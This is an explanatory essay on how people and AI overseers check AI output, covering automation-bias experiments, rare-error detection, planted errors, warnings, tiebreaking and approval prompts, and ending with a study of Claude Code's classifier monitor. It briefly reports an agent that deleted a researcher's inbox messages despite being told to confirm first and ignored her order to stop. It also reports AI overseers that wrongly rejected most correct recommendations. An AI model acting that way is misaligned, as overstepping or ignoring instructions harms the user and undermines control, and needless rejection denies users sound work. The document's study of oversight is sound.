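Skitka's second experiment came close to directly testing a verification-first rule. In it, 144 students flew the same simulator, alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must check every one. She told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about the errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

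Students who were only allowed to check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average. Those ordered to check everything followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. Only the teaching made a statistically significant difference. The on-screen prompt had no effect, and nothing reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. Each group had about 32 individuals or pairs, so the order may have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Still, the students ordered to check followed more than half of the wrong instructions, and those taught about the errors followed 43%.

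Another of her experiments suggests why. Skitka described an aircraft emergency to 70 students, told them what the computer and the gauges each recommended and how reliable each one was, and asked which engine they would shut down. On average they had no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. So the students in the simulator probably followed the aid because they hadn't looked at the gauges. People seem to use contrary evidence sensibly once they have it, but ordering them to verify doesn't reliably make them look for it. The gauges needed only a glance, while confirming a legal citation takes much longer, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to confirm.

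Warnings don't dependably keep reviewers from accepting wrong outputs. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

Holding reviewers accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The result was more encouraging in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable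 for their performance. It is hard to know how far this applies to professional work, since lawyers are already accountable for what they file and invented cases still reach the courts.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's (2021) term for designs that make people think before they can rely on the AI. It significantly reduces over-reliance, but Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, list it among the remedies that also increase under-reliance. Consistent with this, in the judgments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had already answered mostly kept their answers when the AI disagreed, even when it was right. There was no comparison group, however, so this can't show that answering first was the cause. Answering first also loses much of the time the AI would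 save, since the person does the task before seeing the AI's version.

Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with second opinions. They asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's prediction to help them. In two experiments with 428 and 516 participants, some people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's. Those people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. It made no difference whether they were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI. The second opinions seem to have made people less willing to accept the AI's predictions in general, with no clear improvement in telling right ones from wrong ones. In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked relied less on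 wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

Training might work better if reviewers practiced on real failures. Skitka's best-performing group only heard an explanation. Dratsch's radiologists instead saw the AI get ten cases in a row right, and anyone who starts work with a good model has much the same experience. The closest evidence on practice comes from people searching images for things that rarely appear.

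### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

A better model leaves fewer errors to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later studies found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so training doesn't remove it.

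If the same percentages held for a reviewer of AI drafts, improving the model from 50 wrong drafts in 100 to one would reduce the errors the reviewer misses from 3.5 per 100 drafts to 0.3. The better model would still be much safer, but missed errors would fall only about twelvefold while the model's error rate fell fiftyfold, because the reviewer would catch 70% of errors instead of 93%. An organisation that tested its reviewers on an old, error-prone model would therefore overestimate the share of a new model's errors they would catch.

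*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three explanations for the effect. (This Becker is a psychologist, not the METR researcher.) When targets are rare, people may give up the search sooner, they may want more evidence before they call something a target, or their eyes may be drawn less to its distinctive features. The first isn't obviously a fault, since Lijo's ideal reviewer also reads for less time when errors are rare. Haste also isn't the whole problem, because slowing people down doesn't solve it in difficult searches. Becker and colleagues list other attempts that failed to remove the effect, including showing searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at and splitting the image into two halves. Video-recording people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share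 of targets when targets were rare.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this effect on people reviewing AI output, though one may exist. Lijo's experiment is the closest, but his reviewer was an AI model, and he changed the error rate stated in its instructions rather than exposing it to a run of clean drafts. Documents also differ greatly from images. A person looking for a letter T knows exactly what it looks like, whereas an error in a legal letter could be a wrong date, a misdescribed judgment or a missing deadline. That could make rare errors even harder to spot, or reading could be so different from searching images that the percentages don't apply. Still, anyone setting a verification-first rule would be rash to assume that reviewers who caught most errors last year will catch the same share from a better model.

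### Adding a second checker

Adding a second reviewer can help when the first is tired or credulous, but how much depends on whether they miss the same errors and whether each becomes less careful because the other is there. Suppose each misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get through. If each relaxes and misses 50%, 25% get through even when their misses are independent, which is only slightly better than one careful reviewer and takes twice the hours.

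At Breast Screen Victoria, in Australia, two radiologists view every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, call this highly resource-intensive and say it is unclear how much it reduces missed cancers. They cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, with one study finding that double reading reduced the rare-target effect and another finding that it didn't.

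*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several labelers' answers usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But in one of its studies, when only 10% of items were positive, each labeler missed more than half of the positives. Adding more judgments then didn't help, because if each labeler usually misses a positive item, the majority usually will too.

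Skitka's pairs were no better than students working alone at noticing unannounced events or resisting wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, which makes them fairly realistic as second checkers. Her report discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as one reason to expect this result. In an earlier experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people watching a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

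A second check can still be useful if it is made without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion, and preferably by another method, because it then has a better chance of finding different errors. A second signature on a draft the first reviewer has already approved may add very little. The EU's rule for remote biometric identification requires two people to confirm a match separately. However, stricter double-checking also rejects more sound work. If either reviewer can stop a letter, and each wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones, up to 19% of sound letters will be held up.

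Seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers can make people check less, even when everyone works on separate tasks. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. The simulated people learned how good the AI was from their own experience, most reliably when they checked. When tasks were hard and the AI was poor, people who ignored what others did chose to check 29% of the time. That share fell to 0.2% as Biswas increased the influence of seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers.

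Biswas then tested remedies at a middling level of influence, where people checked 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this to 12%, while letting people see colleagues checking raised it to 100%. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because Biswas gave visible checking more than three times the influence of visible non-checking, and weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. The simulation isn't a forecast, and nobody has fitted it to a real office. Still, it suggests that a manager should care whether the charity's staff can see each other checking, since a notice about distrust may have little effect on staff who see their colleagues clicking "accept".

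### Planting errors on purpose

To check that baggage screeners are still paying attention, many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted it, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. An organisation could test reviewers of AI output the same way by slipping drafts with known errors into their queue.

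Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Volunteers searched for letters hidden among similar shapes, with 50 planted targets mixed into 150 to 250 real images. In the experiment that tracked their eye movements, volunteers found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without, and false alarms didn't rise. With planting, fewer of their misses came from never looking at the target. The feedback wasn't essential. The benefit seems to have come mainly from targets no longer feeling rare.

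However, planting one kind of target helped people find that kind but not the other. If the charity plants invented citations, its reviewer may get better at spotting them but no better at noticing that a letter misstates a tenant's deadline. The charity would have to record the errors its AI actually makes, plant those, and update the planted errors whenever the model changes.

Others have found that planting mostly makes people more willing to report a target, whether or not one is there. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but these also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planting with double reading at the same total workload. In the planting condition, one person instead of two searched each image,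 and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, on blurred discs resembling tumours, planting led to more hits and more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in d′. They advised against a clinical trial. Their groups were small, with only seven pairs of initial searchers in each experiment, but false alarms in Becker's experiments were so rare from the start that a small increase would have been hard to see. Planting errors in AI drafts may therefore make reviewers reject somewhat more sound work as well as catch more errors.

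Planting errors is better justified as a way to measure a reviewer's performance. Normally nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed, but whoever plants errors can count how many of those she misses. The test needs a fair number of them. If she finds 35 out of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 57% and 83%, which is precise enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped looking but not to rank two careful ones. Someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong drafts, so the charity would also need to include drafts it knows are sound and count how many she rejects.

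Checking planted letters takes time from real work. At the proportions Becker and colleagues used, a queue of 100 letters would need another 20 to 33 planted ones. At four and a half minutes each, they would take the reviewer one and a half to two and a half hours a day, which she doesn't have. She could fit in a few a week, which would slowly measure her detection rate but probably wouldn't make errors feel common enough to keep her alert. Somebody also has to write convincing errors, and the software has to stop every planted letter from going out, because otherwise any that the reviewer missed would reach a tenant.

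## What default suspicion does to correct outputs

A reviewer can score better on planted errors without getting better at recognising them, by rejecting more letters. Suppose 5 of the housing charity's 100 letters are wrong, and the reviewer approves 90% of the sound letters and half of the wrong ones. If she learns to recognise the errors, she might approve only 20% of the wrong letters without rejecting any more sound ones. She can also reach 20% just by becoming more suspicious, and either way one wrong letter gets through instead of two or three. But with suspicion alone, she approves only about 67% of the sound letters, so she rejects about 31 of them, up from 9 or 10.

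Learning raises her discrimination, d′, from about 1.3 to 2.1, while suspicion leaves d′ at 1.3 and raises her response bias, c, from about −0.6 to 0.2. A notice telling her to distrust AI contains no information about which letters are wrong, so it should mainly change c. Most of the experiments fit that expectation, with one exception.

### What a general warning changes

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tests an instruction very similar to the manager's notice. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted images, either abstract shapes or pictures that might be AI-generated. They first worked alone, then in a later session saw advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice became much worse partway through. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave the rest neutral instructions. The sceptical group performed worse, although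 the researchers had expected it to cope better with the bad advice. Its members could check the advice only by eye, whereas a lawyer can open the statute, so the result is stronger evidence about disbelief than about checking.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model. They gave 400 people two hard questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to count by eye the objects in two photographs of jars. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw plain advice. Others saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", with the model's least certain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out themselves.

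If H is the share of right advice that people take and F is the share of wrong advice they take, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The table applies these formulas to the LSAT results, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice taken (H) | Wrong advice taken (F) | d′ | c |
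|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving out the answer. People also took less of the right advice in both cases, although those drops could be due to chance. People who saw the disclaimer, however, took less wrong advice and slightly more right advice. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing H by F, and only the disclaimer raised that ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is one of many comparisons and each person answered only two LSAT questions. The disclaimer had no such benefit with the jars. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to become less effective as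 people get used to it, which would be a form of alert fatigue.

The jar task is the clearest case of people rejecting everything more often. If any movement towards the advice counts as taking it, leaving out the model's final answer cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and of unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. That leaves d′ at about 0.3 and raises c by about 0.9. People had to calculate the model's recommendation themselves, and some of them probably didn't bother. So an inconvenient design can make people reject sound output without making them suspicious.

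People also cannot easily tell when they have made the wrong decision about the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

Briefly teaching people about AI's weaknesses doesn't necessarily help them judge its answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian high school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Students who had first read a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for students who had read only a general introduction. They accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 36 students, none of these figures is precise. Students who took longer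 to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. This again looks like a change in willingness to accept answers rather than in ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

People who reject a wrong answer also may not find the right one. The students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times and then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times. When they rejected a right answer, they could not solve the puzzle, because Puppart and Aru removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. A reviewer could likewise throw out a bad letter and write another bad one.

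Outside the laboratory, under-reliance can be the more common mistake. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed an incorrect or irrelevant suggestion to a wrong answer in about 4%. These rates depend on how often ChatGPT was right, so they can't show that the students were too suspicious in general. But a warning against over-reliance would have addressed the less common of their two mistakes.

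### Warnings about particular mistakes

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false statements from AI systems while working on a task. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

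General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a randomised trial in which medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with the warning as without it. They also discuss a study by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

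Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of how an AI tends to fail in three kinds of task, and this helped them detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence is limited. No study in their review compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, such as medical claims and routine facts, within the same experiment.

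Specific warnings should work better than general ones, because a general warning makes every letter look equally doubtful and so can't help anyone separate the good from the bad. Suppose the charity knows its AI often gets deadlines wrong. If 20 of the 100 letters contain a deadline, and 4 of the 5 errors are in those letters, then the error rate is 20% among letters with deadlines and 1.25% among the rest. A reviewer who distrusts only the letters with deadlines is using information about where errors occur, so her d′ should rise.

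Practice may help people use such information. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a language model on science problems, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching both facts about AI and practical skills for working with a model, and measuring what pupils do as well as what they report.

Reviewers also need to be able to recognize sound work. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five language models as overseers. The researchers told each model that an AI assistant was sometimes wrong and instructed it to verify the assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The overseers caught nearly every planted error, but the most suspicious one wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when a long account of the assistant's checks came with them. Two models from Anthropic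 barely changed. When the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described, the overseers gave this as a reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections. Adding labels sharply reduced wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them.

People may well behave differently from these models, but a strict verification-first rule makes the same mistake more likely because it treats a failure to confirm a letter as a reason to hold it back. If the charity's reviewer can't find the policy a sound letter relies on, the letter stays in the queue. A link to the policy would help her more than another reminder to be careful.

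### The same problem with false news

Campaigns against false news can also make people doubt true statements. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed mock Facebook posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts contained fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in two versions. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false statements. In both the United States and Poland, four of the six versions reduced belief in the true statements. In Hong Kong, no version significantly affected belief in either the true or the false statements.

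In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered the ratings of false statements by 0.35 points on a four-point scale, and of true statements by 0.11. These fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true from false. But people see far more true news than false, and if they see more than about three true statements for each false one, they lose more total belief in true statements than in false ones. Tips on judging news didn't significantly improve discernment in either country studied.

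The parallel supports the distinction between specific and general warnings, since a fact-check is about a particular claim and a set of tips is not, but it doesn't justify many further conclusions. Hoes and colleagues asked for ratings, while an overseer has to approve or reject something and can usually look for evidence first. The effects had also disappeared when they surveyed the American participants again a week later. A rule at work lasts longer than a Facebook post, and managers can repeat it daily, so its effects on a reviewer could be more persistent, or she could stop noticing the rule.

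### Distrusting a good AI and a poor one

Whether extra suspicion improves decisions depends heavily on how accurate the AI is compared with the person. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets covering 1,229 people, from dermatologists to paid online volunteers. When these people disagreed with the AI, they accepted 34% of its right answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones. By the formulas above, these averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and clearly leaned against taking it.

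About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements in which one side was right. People ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of those, which is about as many as they would have got by tossing a coin. If they had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have been right in 21. (In four of the datasets nobody answered before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated the switching from differences between groups.)

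The tendency to underuse the AI's advice did the most damage where people were bad at the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Taking more of its advice would have helped them considerably.

Berger and colleagues turn this into a formula for joint accuracy, assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. If the person alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, then joint accuracy is

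p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H.

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and she rejects the AI's answer, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and she accepts its answer.

Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and her ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) is 0.5, slightly better than the average in the datasets. If she has no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice (c = 0), then when she disagrees with the AI she accepts 60% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. If a rule of distrust raises c to 1, she accepts 23% of the right advice and 11% of the wrong.

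| What the person does | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Weighs its advice neutrally (d′ = 0.5, c = 0) | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| Weighs it suspiciously (d′ = 0.5, c = 1) | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| Always takes its answer | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Becomes better at judging it (d′ = 1.5, c = 0) | 90.7% | 79.8% |

With the better AI, suspicion lowers joint accuracy by about 6 percentage points. In 100 cases, it leads the reviewer to reject about 2 wrong answers and about 8 right ones that she would otherwise have accepted. With the poorer AI, it leads her to reject about 9 wrong answers and about 6 right ones that she would otherwise have accepted, so joint accuracy rises by about 3 points.

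So default distrust helps when the AI is less accurate than the person and hurts when it is more accurate. Even where distrust helps in this example, she gets 75.2% right, compared with 75% if she ignored the AI, so the tool was hardly worth consulting. Better discrimination improves her results with both the less accurate and the more accurate AI.

A rule that ignores an AI's track record therefore becomes more harmful as the AI improves. The same reviewer, with c still at 1, goes from gaining 3 points to losing 6 as the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%.

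Some real situations resemble the right-hand column. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions, and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. When people had no reward for accuracy, those with AI gave right answers about a third as often as those without it. They abandoned right answers that they would otherwise have given. Strong suspicion of the AI would have helped them a great deal. Paying people for accuracy made them override the AI more often.

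Another argument for a sceptical rule is that AI advice can lower people's standards of evidence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether word puzzles contained a particular theme. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was there, though their accuracy and d′ didn't differ significantly from those of people without AI. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but this knowledge had no effect on their threshold. So a push towards scepticism might restore the standard that people, including experts, would have applied without AI. But it wouldn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a manager would need to measure the original shift to know how much scepticism to encourage.

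### When one mistake is worse than the other

The table treats all mistakes as equally bad. With the 90% accurate AI, distrust loses about 8.4 right answers and avoids 2.2 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Many lawyers would say that accepting an invented case is far worse than that. Bo and colleagues also point out that the high stakes in law and medicine change the trade-off between the two kinds of reliance.

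Suppose the reviewer of the charity's letters has no time to check them and can only approve a letter or write a new one, which takes her 90 minutes. If an escaped error loses 600 minutes, she should write a new letter only when the chance of an error is above 90/600, or 15%. An ordinary letter has a 5% chance of an error, so a vague sense of unease isn't enough reason to replace it. A letter with a deadline has a 20% chance, so she should write a new one. If an escaped error loses 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.5%, and she should write every ordinary letter herself rather than approve it unread.

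High stakes can therefore justify distrusting a very good AI, but they are a better reason to check its work. Under the assumptions of Lijo's model, a reader finds 83% of the errors in about 9 minutes at the lower stakes, and nearly all of them in about 20 minutes at the higher stakes. Either check is much quicker than rewriting sound letters.

The argument from stakes also assumes that rejecting the AI's output is the safer choice. This is often true of a drafted letter, which isn't sent if the reviewer rejects it. But in a yes-or-no decision, rejecting one answer means choosing the other. If an AI correctly identifies a melanoma and a distrustful dermatologist overrules it, the cancer is missed, which is the mistake a cautious rule should prevent. Distrust guards against missed cancers only when the AI finds no cancer, so a hospital that worries mostly about missing them should ask for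 more scrutiny of those results, not of all the AI's output.

Lie detection has the same complication. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study in which people distrusted an AI lie detector more the more certain it was that someone was lying, which made the combined judgments less accurate. According to the headline, this happened because people were reluctant to accuse others, so their scepticism about the machine went together with leniency towards the suspect. That may be defensible, since false accusations can do serious harm and having fewer of them might justify lower accuracy. The parallel with reviewing documents is loose, because nobody feels rude for approving or rejecting a draft. Still, the study suggests that a manager who asks staff for "more suspicion" should say which mistake staff should avoid.

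### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to decide how far to trust the AI. A person and the AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

They tested this by recombining judgments in the ten datasets, pairing every unaided person with every other. The method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45. When the AI was right in a disagreement, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw its advice after giving a different answer of their own. This fits the idea that people are reluctant to abandon their first answers. No organisation was using the method in practice, and tiebreakers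 might behave differently if they knew that a colleague had just disagreed with a machine.

The method did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. In those cases, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice, and final accuracy was about 12 points lower. The method still improved accuracy on average because the AI was right 77% of the time, and accuracy in those cases was about 10 points higher. On these figures, ordinary advice is the better choice for an organisation that considers letting an AI's mistake through more than about three times as bad as overruling its right answer.

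The simple version of the formula makes tiebreaking look better than it is. If the reviewer in the example had a tiebreaker as good as herself, and everyone's errors were independent, together they would be right 90% of the time with the 90% accurate AI and 78.8% with the 60% accurate one. Real errors aren't independent, because hard cases are hard for everybody. People working alone in the datasets were right about 69% of the time, so independent tiebreakers would have rejected about 69% of the AI's wrong answers, but the actual tiebreakers rejected 47%. Going by the averages, tiebreakers reached the right answer in about 21 of the 34 disagreements, the same number people would have got right by always siding with the AI. The method is therefore about as accurate on average as the AI alone, but a person has endorsed every final answer, which could be useful to an organisation that the law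 requires to keep people in charge.

The tiebreaker method takes more labour, because it needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for fake hotel reviews. An organisation could reserve its best people for the tiebreaker role. When the first judge was one of the weaker performers, a strong tiebreaker made the method 17 points more accurate than giving that judge AI advice. With another weak performer as tiebreaker, it was about a point less accurate. On the fake hotel reviews, two judges who are barely better than chance can't reliably correct an AI that is right 87% of the time.

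The first person also has to judge every case unaided. For the charity's letters, that would mean writing a letter before looking at the draft, so the method suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether a tenant qualifies for help. When the person and the AI agree, there is no further checking, so the tiebreaker never sees the cases where both are wrong, which were about 10 of every 100 in the datasets.

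## Deciding when to ask a person for approval

The strictest verification-first rule applies to an AI's actions as well as its writing, and requires a person to approve each action before it runs. Suppose the housing charity replaces its drafting tool with an agent that opens a tenant's record, writes the letter, updates the record and emails the letter. Under this rule, the agent stops before each step to ask the reviewer for approval. A hundred letters a day would produce 400 requests, which would take her 67 minutes at ten seconds each. Many would be for steps she would almost never refuse, such as opening a record.

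Requiring a person's approval has obvious appeal when an action can't be undone. A reviewer can correct a bad email only before it is sent. But telling the agent to ask first may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If the software had enforced an approval prompt, it would have blocked each deletion until she agreed, though after dozens of prompts she might have started approving them without reading.

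### Learning to click through

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from 2000 to 2019, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss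 the alerts that could prevent harm.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may be overloaded, with too much work and too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. With approval prompts, an overloaded reviewer needs fewer decisions of every kind, while a desensitised one mainly needs the software to stop repeating questions she has already answered.

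Browser warnings show how much people's responses depend on what they have learned to expect. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox between April and July 2013. Warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites were almost always correct, and people clicked past only 7% to 23% of them. Browsers also warn when they can't confirm a site's identity, often just because its owner has set it up badly. People clicked past 33% of those warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

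In Chrome, people also dismissed the most common identity warning more often and more quickly than the rarer ones. It made up 56% of the total, and people clicked past it 81.8% of the time, in about half of those cases within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6% of the total. People clicked past 57.4% of them, in half of those cases within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so some of the quick clicks may have been sensible.

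Requiring more clicks didn't help much. Chrome's designers added a second click to warnings about malicious sites as a deterrent, yet people clicked past them more often than past Firefox's one-click version. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that later clicks rarely change it. An "Are you sure?" box after each approval prompt would therefore probably slow the charity's reviewer down without making her more careful.

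People are likely to stop paying attention to approval prompts under the strict rule sooner than to either kind of warning. A drug alert appears because the software has detected a possible problem, whereas the charity's agent asks about everything it does.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

The approval rate hardly distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who has stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of commands, and one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%.

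The drug alerts show that this problem occurs in practice. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides to be appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital whose software produced 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions from 2019 to 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

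*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015) describes another hospital, where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist, hear why the drugs were a bad combination and get a password that changed every day. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts. They may have been wrong to do so, but they knew about the warnings.

In other settings, high override rates did include bad decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, where many unimportant alerts had already been screened out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, 31.8% were inappropriate, and some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

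The click-through rate also depends on whether the software remembers earlier decisions. Firefox remembered a person's decision about a site, while Chrome showed its warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who avoids one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. We can tell whether people are paying attention only if we know which requests they should have refused.

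### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic had that knowledge in a study of Claude Code, its coding agent, because it planted the dangerous requests itself. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

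A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

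| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
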